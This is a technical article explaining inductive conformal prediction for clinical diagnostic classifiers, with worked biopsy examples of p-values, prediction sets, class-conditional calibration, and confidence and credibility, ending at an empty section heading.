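# Inductive conformal prediction for clinical classifiers: certain and uncertain predictions, correctness and error rate

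## Why a diagnostic classifier needs a way to say it is unsure

Inductive conformal prediction is a statistical method for judging how far to rely on a single output of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as diagnoses. The method compares each new patient with past patients whose diagnoses doctors have established. A hospital can use that comparison to decide which predictions to act on and which to send to a clinician. Computer scientists at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed the underlying theory in the late 1990s, and some of its first applications were in medicine.

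### A score of 0.93

Suppose a pathology department runs a classifier on images of biopsies, the small tissue samples that doctors take when they suspect cancer. For each image, the program outputs a score between 0 and 1 for "malignant" and assigns the remainder to "benign". A score of 0.93 for "malignant" does not necessarily mean a 93% chance of cancer, because training only adjusts the program until its outputs match the known labels reasonably well. It does not guarantee that 93 of every 100 images with this score are malignant.

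Statisticians call a model calibrated when its scores match the frequencies. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, illustrate this with a forecaster who gave a chance of rain between 70% and 80% on each of 50 days. The forecasts were about right if it rained on 38 of those days, but the percentages were unreliable if it rained on only 20.

*Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models*, a comparison of breast cancer detectors, distinguishes how well a model tells the classes apart from how close its predicted probabilities of malignancy are to the true ones. The usual measures of quality, accuracy and AUROC (the probability that a random malignant case scores higher than a random benign one), test only the first. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order.

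In pathology, a model can rank high on AUROC and low on calibration, or the reverse. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight foundation models, which are large pre-trained networks adapted to a task by fitting a small classifier on top. On lymph-node images, with only 1% of the training labels, H-Optimus-0 had the best AUROC of the eight (0.982) but ranked seventh on calibration. On a set of breast images, CLIP ranked last on AUROC and first on calibration, largely because it put 92% of the images into one class and so barely distinguished between them.

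The direction of the error is also hard to predict. Older work on neural networks mostly warned of over-confidence. But in Koyun's tests, 252 of 288 combinations of model, dataset and number of labels gave scores that were less confident than the results justified, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports the same tendency for newer image networks on familiar kinds of data. Koyun also found that changing one training setting, the strength of regularization, left the models' ranking by AUROC largely intact but greatly changed their ranking by calibration. A pathologist therefore has no standard correction to apply to a score of 0.93.

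Temperature scaling, the simplest way to repair the scores, divides the model's raw outputs by a single number fitted on held-out cases. It often helps a good deal, but it failed to reduce the error in 49 of Koyun's 288 combinations. It also does little for the patients who matter most here, those whose cases divide experts. *SCALE* (Liu and Hassanpour, 2026) tested eight models on images of colorectal polyps that seven pathologists had each labelled, and measured the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. The gap was between 0.022 and 0.045 over all images, but between 0.111 and 0.310 on the images that split the pathologists four to three. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap for that group only from 0.191 to 0.175. The group has just 164 images, spread over 15 bins, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of roughly 0.1 by chance. Chance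 may therefore explain the lowest figure, but it is unlikely to explain the highest.

A classifier that is right on 95% of 1,000 biopsies gets 50 wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which 50. Vazquez and Facelli's main criticism of clinical models in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (2022) is that developers report figures for a whole population, while doctors decide about one patient at a time. They add that predictions are likely to be least reliable for patients unlike those in the training data, and that these patients are often from underserved groups.

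### The reject option

A physician who is unsure about an unusual case asks a colleague. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue that medical software should similarly be able to flag uncertain predictions. They note that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 could not do this and gave an answer for every patient.

Engineers call the missing feature the reject option. The system outputs a diagnosis for some cases and refers the rest to a person. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rejection rule and the general relation between how often a system errs and how often it declines to answer. Reducing errors means referring more cases, so the designer has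 to choose a balance between the two.

Chow's rule weighs the penalty for a wrong diagnosis against the penalty for a referral. If these are 1 and 0.1, giving an answer has the lower expected penalty only when the chance of being wrong is below 0.1. The system should therefore output its best candidate when that candidate's probability exceeds 0.9, as it does for the biopsy with 0.93, and refer the patient otherwise.

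However, the rule is optimal for true probabilities, and the scores discussed above are not true probabilities. If only 80 of 100 images with a score of 0.93 are malignant, the real chance of error is 0.2, and the rule fails to refer a case that it should.

There is a second gap. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, separate two reasons for declining to answer:

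- Ambiguity: the case lies where the classes overlap, or where the model is too crude to trace the boundary between them. More training data may not help, for instance when the image simply lacks the feature that would settle the matter.
- Novelty: the case is unlike anything in the training data, because the condition is rare, a sensor is broken or the patient population has changed. Kompa and colleagues give the example of a patient with mirrored organs whose scan goes to a program for locating organs.

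A threshold on the score is designed to flag ambiguous images, but it can miss unfamiliar ones. A two-class program must give "benign" and "malignant" scores that add up to 1 even when the slide shows neither, so an unfamiliar image may well score 0.93 for one of them.

### What conformal prediction adds

Conformal prediction keeps the reject option but uses the score only to rank cases by how odd they look, not as a probability. For the new biopsy, it measures how odd the image would be if the diagnosis were benign, and how odd if it were malignant. For each diagnosis, it then calculates the share of past patients, each taken with their true diagnosis, who look at least as odd. This share is the conformal p-value of that diagnosis. Applying the same transformation to every score leaves the p-values unchanged as long as it preserves the scores' order. Under a modest assumption about the patients,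 the method guarantees a limit on how often it will exclude the true diagnosis.

The idea came out of conversations in the summer of 1996. Alexander Gammerman had hired Vladimir Vapnik and Vladimir Vovk. Vapnik was writing a book on support vector machines, a classification method that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and Vovk specialized in the mathematics of randomness. Vovk recalls in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) that before he met Vapnik, he had not taken seriously the assumption that data points are independent draws from one source. Vapnik relied on this assumption so heavily that he often left it unstated.

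Two years later Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), in *Learning by Transduction*, published a way to attach a confidence to each single prediction. They explained that if the doubt about a prediction is 0.05, the prediction is as likely to fail as a £1 ticket in a fair lottery is to win £20. They tested the method on telling handwritten 2s from 7s, with 800 training images and 100 test images. Used as a classifier, the new algorithm made five errors, while the ordinary support vector machine made one. The method was more useful when they kept the ordinary machine's predictions and added their own measures of reliability. One of these measured how normal the new image looked. It was at its maximum for 93 images, and all 93 predictions were right. The single error was among the remaining images, which had lower values. By then the group was applying the method to patient records from a Scottish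 hospital. Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999), in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, followed with the pair of reliability measures that clinical studies still report.

This first version is transductive, meaning that it predicts each new case directly from the old ones without first forming a general rule. The program must add the new patient to the data with each candidate diagnosis in turn and refit the model every time. With two possible diagnoses, 1,000 new patients require 2,000 rounds of training, which is infeasible for a large neural network.

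The inductive version, also called split conformal prediction, sets aside some labelled cases and trains the model once on the others. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues with introducing it. For each new patient, the program runs the trained model and looks up where the result falls among stored scores. Gammerman and Vovk (2007) point out in *Hedging predictions in machine learning* that this loses some precision, because the cases set aside can no longer help to train the model. The loss is worth accepting in a clinical product, because a model refitted for every patient would be a different model each time, and the hospital wants to run the same software it tested.

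### Four groups of labelled cases

Building and testing such a system takes four separate groups of patients with known diagnoses. The developer fits the classifier on the proper training set. The program compares each new patient with those in the calibration set. The developer uses the validation set to choose the thresholds that separate certain predictions from uncertain ones, and uses the test set only once, after the system is finished, to measure how well it performs.

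The separation matters because a model's scores fit its training images unusually well, so almost any new patient would look odd by comparison. Thresholds have a similar problem. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one that works best on some group of patients has partly fitted it to chance features of that group, and needs new patients to find out how good the choice was.

The terminology can confuse readers of the clinical literature. Many papers use "validation set" for the calibration set, the cases that new cases are compared against. "Calibration" can also mislead, because a calibrated model is one whose scores match observed frequencies, but a calibration set does not correct the scores.

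The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration patients and the new patient were equally likely to have arrived in any order. With 99 calibration patients, the new patient therefore has a 1% chance of being the most unusual of the hundred and a 5% chance of being among the five most unusual. The guarantee rests on that count, so it holds however good or poor the classifier is and whatever the distribution of the data.

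Exchangeability can fail in ordinary ways. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* deals with several recordings from each person. Two coughs from one person share a throat, a microphone and a room, so counting them as separate cases overstates the amount of independent evidence and tends to make coverage figures look too good. The same problem arises with biopsy images when pieces of one slide land in different groups. Koyun split one collection that way and treats the resulting within-hospital figures as an optimistic upper bound. Exchangeability can also fail when the data come from a different source. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* warns that its guarantee does not automatically extend to a second image collection, where both the image acquisition and the mix of disease grades differ.

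### The prediction set

The user first picks a significance level ε, the highest acceptable probability that the answer will omit the true diagnosis. The program then outputs a prediction set of every diagnosis whose p-value exceeds ε. If ε is 5% and the patients are exchangeable, the set contains the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time.

A smaller ε makes errors less frequent but predictions less specific. Gammerman and Vovk show this with a patient who had acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. At ε = 10%, the prediction set contained only dyspepsia, which was correct. At 5%, it contained dyspepsia and cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), and at 1%, it contained five diagnoses, including appendicitis. At ε = 0, it would contain all nine and be useless.

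The 95% is an average over patients and doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for any individual patient. Kompa and colleagues compare it to the average five-year survival for everyone with a certain cancer, as opposed to a forecast based on one patient's own record. No method can guarantee an individual figure of this kind without further assumptions. Conformal prediction alone therefore does not fix the weakness that Liu and Hassanpour measured, where a good average hid poor results on the hard cases.

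With two diagnoses only four sets are possible.

| Prediction set | What the comparison found | Usual handling |
|---|---|---|
| {benign} | Only "benign" fits well enough | Certain: act on it |
| {malignant} | Only "malignant" fits well enough | Certain: act on it |
| {benign, malignant} | Both fit, and the program cannot exclude either | Uncertain: refer to a clinician |
| { } (empty) | Neither fits | Uncertain: refer to a clinician |

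Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues match the two uncertain outcomes to the two reasons for rejection. A set with both diagnoses indicates ambiguity, and an empty set indicates novelty. They also point out that a set with both diagnoses is always correct, since it must include the true one, while an empty set is always an error. The tolerated 5% error rate therefore applies to all four kinds of set together, and the error rate among single-diagnosis sets can be higher or lower.

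Empty sets are an imperfect sign of novelty, because many can belong to patients who are only slightly unusual. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of patients and the user sets ε to 5%. The method will exclude the true diagnosis for close to 5% of patients, because that is the rate the user asked for, but wrong single-diagnosis sets can account for only about one percentage point of that. The remaining four or so must be empty sets. Gammerman and Vovk saw this pattern with handwritten digits, where empty sets began to appear once the program had stopped producing sets with several digits. An empty set does not mean that the tissue is neither benign nor malignant, and they advise looking at other values of ε before concluding that no prediction is possible.

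## From calibration cases to a p-value for each diagnosis

Once the classifier is trained, a program can compute the p-values by counting, and the prediction set follows directly from them. Any classifier will work if it outputs a number for each diagnosis.

### The calculation

For the biopsy classifier, the calculation has five steps:

1. Fit the classifier on the proper training set, then leave it unchanged.
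2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is large when a case fits a diagnosis badly. The usual choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the diagnosis.
3. Score each of the n calibration cases under its true diagnosis. If the classifier gives a biopsy 0.81 for "malignant", the biopsy scores 0.19 if it was in fact malignant and 0.81 if it was benign.
4. Score the new patient under each candidate diagnosis in turn, as if that diagnosis were true. The biopsy with 0.93 for "malignant" scores 0.07 under "malignant" and 0.93 under "benign".
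5. For each candidate diagnosis, count the calibration scores that are at least as large as the new patient's, add one, and divide by n + 1.

The last step gives the conformal p-value. If Sᵢ is the score of calibration case i and S(y) is the new patient's score under diagnosis y, then

p(y) = (number of calibration cases with Sᵢ ≥ S(y), plus 1) / (n + 1)

As Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explain, each p-value tests the hypothesis that the patient has the corresponding diagnosis. A small value is evidence against that hypothesis. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the same formula with the inequality reversed, because its scores are high when a case fits well.

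Suppose the calibration set has ten benign and ten malignant biopsies with these invented scores:

| True diagnosis | Scores of the calibration cases, in order |
|---|---|
| Benign | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.34, 0.48, 0.71 |
| Malignant | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.14, 0.19, 0.27, 0.38, 0.52, 0.66, 0.85 |

The new biopsy scores 0.07 under "malignant". Fifteen of the twenty calibration scores are at least that large, so the p-value is 16/21, or 0.76. Under "benign" it scores 0.93, which is higher than all twenty, so the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. At ε = 5% the prediction set is {malignant}, because the p-value for "benign" is just below 0.05.

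A less clear biopsy, with 0.60 for "malignant", scores 0.40 under "malignant" and 0.60 under "benign". Five calibration scores are at least as large as the first score and three are at least as large as the second, so the p-values are 6/21 (0.29) for "malignant" and 4/21 (0.19) for "benign". The prediction set therefore contains both diagnoses at ε = 10% and only "malignant" at ε = 20%. The two p-values do not add up to 1 because they are not probabilities of the diagnoses.

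Many papers use a cutoff score instead of p-values. The tutorial *Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Sousa, 2022) sorts the calibration scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the cutoff. The set then contains every diagnosis whose score does not exceed the cutoff. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that this gives the same sets as the p-values. With the twenty scores above and ε = 10%, the cutoff is the 19th smallest score, 0.71, so the set includes any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.29. For this score, the conformal method amounts to a threshold on the classifier's output. Unlike an ordinary threshold, it is set using labelled cases and comes with a guarantee.

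### The plus one and ties

The plus one counts the new patient as one of the n + 1 people compared. Without it, a diagnosis with a score above all twenty calibration scores would have a p-value of zero, and the program would exclude it at every ε. But a new patient's score under the true diagnosis will be the highest of the 21 about once in 21 times, so a user who had asked for an error rate of 1% would get nearly 5%.

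The formula also counts ties in favor of keeping a diagnosis, which is safe but can make the sets larger than necessary. If no two scores are equal, the error rate is ε(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number, divided by n + 1. This gives 4.8% for 20 calibration cases at ε = 5%, and 3.9% for 50. With ties it can be much lower. If every score is the same, all p-values equal 1 and no diagnosis is excluded.

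Ties are common when a score can take only a few values. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-4o 30 times per patient whether the clinical notes pointed to a risk of death in hospital. The share of "yes" answers can take only 31 values, so many patients would have the same score. The researchers therefore used the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, which vary more finely.

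The theoretical remedy is to break ties at random. The smoothed p-value that Vovk describes counts the larger calibration scores in full. It multiplies the number of tied scores, including the new patient's own, by a random number θ between 0 and 1:

p(y) = (number with Sᵢ > S(y) + θ × (number with Sᵢ = S(y), plus 1)) / (n + 1)

The error rate is then exactly ε, but the same biopsy can get different answers on different runs. For the biopsy with 0.93, the smoothed p-value of "benign" is θ/21, so at ε = 1% the program would exclude "benign" whenever θ was 0.21 or less. Whether a clinician saw the case would depend on a random draw, which is hard to defend in a hospital. The rest of this section uses the unsmoothed formula, which avoids this problem.

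### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee is that the p-value of the true diagnosis is ε or less with probability at most ε. The proof needs only exchangeability.

The n calibration patients and the new patient each have a score under their true diagnosis. The p-value of the new patient's true diagnosis is the share of these n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the new patient's. We call a patient extreme if at most k of the n + 1 scores, including their own, are at least as large as theirs, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. The new patient's p-value is ε or less exactly when the new patient is extreme.

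At most k people can be extreme, because every extreme person scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring extreme person, and by definition at most k people score that high or higher. Under exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 people, so the probability that the new patient is extreme is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most ε.

The proof requires the classifier to treat the calibration patients and the new patient alike, so the calibration patients must not have influenced the classifier. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* did not meet this condition, because it used the calibration set both to tune the model's settings and to compute p-values. The proof therefore does not apply to those p-values. The resulting error could be small, but measuring it requires fresh test cases.

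The probability in the guarantee is an average over the choice of both the calibration patients and the new patient, as if a hospital recruited a new calibration set for every new patient. In practice, a hospital uses one set for thousands of patients, so its long-run error rate can be somewhat above or below ε, depending on which patients it recruited.

### Choosing a nonconformity score

The proof works for any score, so the choice of score affects only how useful the sets are. A program that used random numbers as scores would keep its guarantee, but at ε = 5% each diagnosis, true or false, would be in about 95% of the sets.

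The main alternative to one minus the candidate diagnosis's probability is the margin, which is the highest probability among the other diagnoses minus the candidate's probability. With only two diagnoses, both scores give identical p-values. If the candidate has probability P, the margin is (1 − P) − P, which equals 2(1 − P) − 1, so the two scores put the cases in the same order.

With three or more diagnoses, the results can differ. Suppose the classifier gives one patient probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. For the leading diagnosis, one minus the probability is 0.50 for both patients, but the margin is −0.05 for the first and −0.25 for the second, because the first patient's second diagnosis is almost as probable as the leading one. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data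 Scarcity*, rescaled the margin to run from 0 to 1, which leaves the p-values unchanged.

Earlier experiments with neural networks found that one minus the probability gives fewer diagnoses per set on average, while the margin gives more sets with exactly one diagnosis. Aleksandrova and Chertov (2021), in *How Nonconformity Functions and Difficulty of Datasets Impact the Efficiency*, tested this with eight kinds of classifier on 11 real and 5 artificial datasets. The pattern held in most cases. One exception was classifiers that take a vote among the nearest past cases, for which the margin was the better choice. When the classifier was very accurate, the choice of score had no effect.

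The margin is attractive for clinical use because more single-diagnosis sets would mean fewer referrals. But on some datasets, only about half of the single-label sets contained the true label. Aleksandrova and Chertov also proposed combining the two scores. Their combination uses one minus the probability at level ε, but takes the margin's answer when only the margin, at level ε/2, gives a single label. Their tests of the error rate were encouraging, but the proof above covers one score at a time. For the combination, adding the two error probabilities guarantees only a limit of 1.5ε.

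Both scores are calculated from the classifier's probabilities, so they carry over its errors. If an image of unfamiliar tissue gets 0.93 for "malignant", its p-value for "malignant" is still 0.76 in the example. Empty sets don't solve this problem. With two diagnoses and one minus the probability as the score, a set is empty only if both probabilities are too low, which happens when they are close to 0.5. If the cutoff for the score were 0.40, a biopsy with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would get an empty set. With this score, an empty set therefore indicates an ambiguous image more than a novel one. At a given ε, a two-diagnosis program that uses this score can produce empty sets or sets with both diagnoses, but never some of each.

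A score based on distance can do better with unfamiliar cases. One such score, the nonconformity version of an example that Vovk gives, is the distance to the nearest case in the proper training set with the candidate diagnosis, divided by the distance to the nearest case with any other diagnosis. If the nearest malignant case is at distance 2 and the nearest benign one at distance 6, the score is 0.33 under "malignant" and 3 under "benign". An image far from all the training cases might have distances of 50 and 52, which gives scores close to 1 under both diagnoses. If most calibration cases score well below 1, both p-values will be small, and the set will be empty because the image is unlike the training cases. But the method needs a measure of distance that puts medically similar cases close together, and it loses its advantage where the classes overlap so much that many ordinary cases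 also score near 1.

### Comparing like with like

The worked example compared the new biopsy with all twenty calibration cases, whatever their diagnosis. This is called pooled calibration, and its guarantee holds only on average across sick and healthy patients. Vovk points out that if a method errs more often for one sex than for the other, both men and women can object to being given the average as their own probability of error. The same objection applies to diagnoses, where the consequences can be severe.

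Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the program uses pooled calibration at ε = 5%. It will exclude the true diagnosis for about 50 patients. A classifier that has seen mostly healthy people tends to give sick patients a low probability of disease, so the sick are over-represented among the oddest cases. If 25 of the 50 errors are sick patients, the result is:

| Group | Patients | True diagnosis excluded | True diagnosis included |
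|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 950 | 25 | 97.4% |
| Sick | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

The program meets its 95% target but excludes the disease for half of those who have it. A program that answered {healthy} for all 1,000 patients would also reach 95%. Whenever a disease affects at most a fraction ε of patients, a program can satisfy the pooled guarantee and still miss every case.

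*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) expresses the relation as an identity in which the rare class's shortfall from the overall coverage equals the common class's surplus multiplied by the ratio of their sizes. In the table, the surplus is 2.37 percentage points and the ratio is 19, which gives a shortfall of 45 points. The identity cannot predict how large the surplus will be, but it explains why a surplus that looks harmless in the common class can accompany a serious failure in the rare one.

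To see how large the effect is in practice, they tested classifiers on four sets of chemical compounds with a target of 90%:

| Dataset | Share of rare class | Rare class covered, pooled | Rare class covered, class-conditional | Average labels per set, pooled → class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Entry into the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
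| Cell stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

Overall coverage on the brain dataset was 90.2%, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem. Poorly calibrated probabilities were not the cause, since the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was between 0.04 and 0.10.

Class-conditional calibration, the remedy in the table, compares the new patient under each candidate diagnosis only with calibration patients who have that diagnosis. (It is a form of Mondrian conformal prediction, which takes its name from the painter's grids of rectangles and allows any fixed grouping of cases.) If nᵧ calibration cases have diagnosis y, the p-value becomes

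p(y) = (number of calibration cases with diagnosis y and Sᵢ ≥ S(y), plus 1) / (nᵧ + 1)

The same proof applies when restricted to patients with diagnosis y. For patients who have the disease, the set therefore omits it with probability at most ε, and for healthy patients, it omits the healthy label with probability at most ε. A hospital can also choose a different ε for each diagnosis, such as a smaller one for cancer than for benign tissue. *CPSign* (Arvidsson McShane, Norinder and colleagues, 2024), which covers software for predicting the properties of chemical compounds, describes class-by-class ranking as the usual practice.

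For the biopsy with 0.93, eight of the ten malignant calibration cases score at least 0.07, so the p-value of "malignant" is 9/11, or 0.82. None of the ten benign cases scores 0.93 or more, so the p-value of "benign" is 1/11, or 0.09. At ε = 5% the set now contains both diagnoses, so the biopsy goes to a clinician.

The method's usual drawback is larger prediction sets. In the toxicity data, the average set had 1.75 of the two possible labels, so most compounds got no definite answer. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found the same trade-off on 15 datasets, including breast lesions, thyroid disease and hospital readmissions. With a 90% coverage target, pooled calibration covered 30.5% of the rare class on average, while class-conditional calibration covered 92.2%. However, class-conditional calibration also raised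 the share of cases without a single-label set from 12.5% to 38.3%. Much of the apparent efficiency of pooled calibration thus came from single-label sets that wrongly excluded the rare class.

The problem can also arise when the classes are about equal in size. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues balanced their data so that about half the patients had died in hospital. Pooled calibration covered 90.4% of all patients, but 99.7% of those who died and only 81.1% of those who survived. GPT-4o had answered "yes" for nearly everyone, which made the survivors look unusual. Coverage is lower for the class that the classifier handles badly, which need not be the rare one.

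The balancing also creates a problem for pooled calibration. Only 19.3% of the original admissions ended in death. If each group's coverage stayed the same, overall coverage at that mix would be about 85%, below the 90% target. Class-conditional calibration avoids this problem because its guarantee holds within each group whatever the mix. It still requires new patients with a given diagnosis to resemble the calibration patients who had it.

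### How many calibration cases an exclusion needs

In the last calculation, "benign" had a p-value of 1/11 even though the biopsy looked less benign than every benign calibration case. No image, however extreme, could have done better. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), because the count in the formula cannot fall below zero and the plus one is always there. The program can exclude a diagnosis only if 1/(n + 1) is no larger than ε:

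| Level (1 − ε) | Fewest calibration cases that allow an exclusion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

A study of prostate biopsies in Stockholm used the 99.9% level. The minimum number of cases rises by one if a program keeps diagnoses whose p-value exactly equals ε. CPSign does this, as does the multiple sclerosis study *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*. At its 95% level, that study therefore needed at least 20 cases instead of 19.

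With class-conditional calibration, the minimum applies to each diagnosis separately. If 2% of patients have a disease, a hospital would have to label about 4,950 randomly chosen patients to expect 99 with the disease. To output {benign}, the program must exclude "malignant", which requires enough malignant calibration cases. With only 30, the p-value of "malignant" can never be below 1/31, or about 3.2%. At ε = 1%, every set would then include "malignant", so the program could output {malignant} for some patients but could never output {benign}.

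With the minimum of 99 malignant calibration cases for ε = 1%, the program can exclude cancer only if a new biopsy looks less malignant than all 99. If a pathologist has wrongly labelled one clearly benign biopsy as malignant, its score may be so high that hardly any new biopsy exceeds it. With 999 cases, the program can exclude cancer even if up to nine of them score at least as high as the new biopsy, so a single wrong label matters much less.

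Reusing scarce cases doesn't lower the smallest possible p-value. Zhou and Zhan repeated the split into proper training and calibration sets 100 times and averaged the p-values, which made the results more stable. But an average of numbers that are all at least 1/(n + 1) is also at least 1/(n + 1). The averages also lack the exact guarantee. Zhou and Zhan stress this and call the averages aggregate conformity scores instead of p-values.

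Another option is to share calibration cases between diagnoses. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) does this for problems with many classes and few examples of each, by grouping classes whose scores have similar distributions. Each group then has more calibration cases than any of its members alone, but the guarantee applies to the group as a whole. If the scores of a rare cancer differ from those of the more common diseases in its group, the program can again miss that cancer at a rate above ε.

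## Confidence and credibility for a single patient

A prediction set depends on the ε that the user picks, so the same patient may have one diagnosis in the set at 5% and two at 1%. Confidence and credibility summarize the p-values without fixing ε. The program predicts the diagnosis with the largest p-value and reports two numbers with it:

- Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value. It is high when every alternative diagnosis fits badly.
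- Credibility is the largest p-value. It is low when even the best diagnosis fits badly.

The biopsy with 0.93 for "malignant" had pooled p-values of 0.76 for "malignant" and 0.048 for "benign". The prediction is therefore "malignant", with a confidence of 0.952 and a credibility of 0.76. With only 20 calibration cases, no biopsy can have a higher confidence, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/21.

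The prediction sets also give both values. When ε is close to 0, the set contains every diagnosis. As ε rises, the diagnoses drop out in order of their p-values, lowest first. Only the best one is left once ε reaches the second-largest p-value, so confidence is the highest level 1 − ε at which the set holds a single diagnosis. The set becomes empty once ε reaches the largest p-value, so credibility is the smallest ε at which the set is empty. Gammerman and Vovk's formal definition of confidence requires "at most one" diagnosis, which also covers ties. If the two best diagnoses both have a p-value of 0.30, the set never holds exactly one, but the confidence is still 0.70.

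Some published definitions of confidence and credibility are misworded. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the right formula for confidence but say in words that it equals the second-largest p-value. By that wording, a patient whose second-largest p-value is 0.02 would have a confidence of 0.02 instead of 0.98. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, correctly call the second-largest p-value γ and the confidence 1 − γ. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, define credibility using the "largest" ε at which the prediction set is empty, when they need the smallest, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the error. A set that is empty at one ε is also empty at every larger one, so the largest such ε would be the same for every patient.

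### Three biopsies

Suppose three biopsies have these invented p-values. The prediction is "malignant" for all of them.

| Biopsy | p-value, malignant | p-value, benign | Confidence | Credibility | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.42 | Clear |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Ambiguous |
| C | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.03 | Unusual |

For biopsy A, the label "benign" fits badly, and "malignant" fits about as well as it does for many malignant cases. A hospital might accept the prediction of malignancy, or move the biopsy to the front of the queue for a pathologist's report.

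For biopsy B, both diagnoses fit fairly well. A pathologist might order another stain or ask a colleague, and should give little weight to the fact that "malignant" fits slightly better.

Biopsy C has the highest confidence of the three, but only because "benign" fits even worse than "malignant". A hospital that sorted its biopsies by confidence alone would treat C as the safest prediction. Since neither label fits well, the pathologist might first check that the slide shows the right tissue and that the staining and the scan worked, then consider conditions outside the program's two categories.

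The same pattern appears with handwritten digits. Gammerman and Vovk describe a 6 that their program read as a 4, with a confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. The true digit had a p-value of 0.38%. Saunders and colleagues trained a program on 500 digits to tell 8s from all others, and it got three of 100 test digits wrong. Those three predictions had confidence between 95% and 99% but credibility between 0.8% and 4.6%. They proposed rejecting predictions whose credibility falls below a threshold, which would be set higher where errors are more serious. But they did not report the credibility of the 97 correct predictions, so it is unknown how many of those would also be rejected.

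Clinical papers sometimes use "confidence" to mean credibility as well. *Targeted CSF metabolomics and conformal prediction improve diagnostic accuracy*, a study of patients with a build-up of fluid in the brain, plots each patient by the two p-values and describes points near the origin as lower-confidence predictions. By the definitions above, these predictions have low credibility, but their confidence is high, as it is for biopsy C.

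With two possible diagnoses, the prediction, its confidence and its credibility carry the same information as the p-values. Vovk (2012) points out in *Cross-conformal predictors* that this is not true in general. For the patient with abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses, the summary would be dyspepsia, with a confidence of 94.28% and a credibility of 80.56%. It would not show that cholecystitis had the second-highest p-value, or that appendicitis, with a p-value of 1.23%, was still in the prediction set at ε = 1%, so a doctor worried about missing appendicitis needs the full list of p-values.

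### From the two values to the prediction set

Let p₁ be the largest p-value and p₂ the second largest. The set at level ε contains every diagnosis whose p-value exceeds ε, so it holds exactly one diagnosis when p₁ > ε and p₂ ≤ ε. Since p₁ is the credibility, the first condition says that credibility exceeds ε. The second is equivalent to 1 − p₂ ≥ 1 − ε, and 1 − p₂ is the confidence. Therefore:

the set at level ε holds exactly one diagnosis if and only if confidence ≥ 1 − ε and credibility > ε

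The prediction set for biopsy A contains exactly one diagnosis for any ε from 0.02 up to, but not including, 0.42. For B the range is 0.20 to 0.30, and for C it is 0.01 to 0.03. At ε = 0.05, the set for A is {malignant}, the set for B contains both diagnoses, and the set for C is empty.

A patient's prediction cannot fail both conditions at the same ε. If confidence is too low, p₂ exceeds ε. p₁ is at least as large, so it does too, and the prediction set contains more than one diagnosis. If credibility is too low, neither p-value exceeds ε and the set is empty.

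A hospital can also set the two thresholds separately. Gammerman and Vovk suggest trusting a prediction when confidence is close to 100% and credibility is not low, say at least 5%. If "close to 100%" means at least 99%, a prediction passes only if the prediction set contains only that diagnosis at every ε from 1% to just under 5%. This is stricter than using either level alone. None of the three biopsies would pass, because A and B fall short on confidence and C falls short on credibility.

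### What a confidence of 0.98 means

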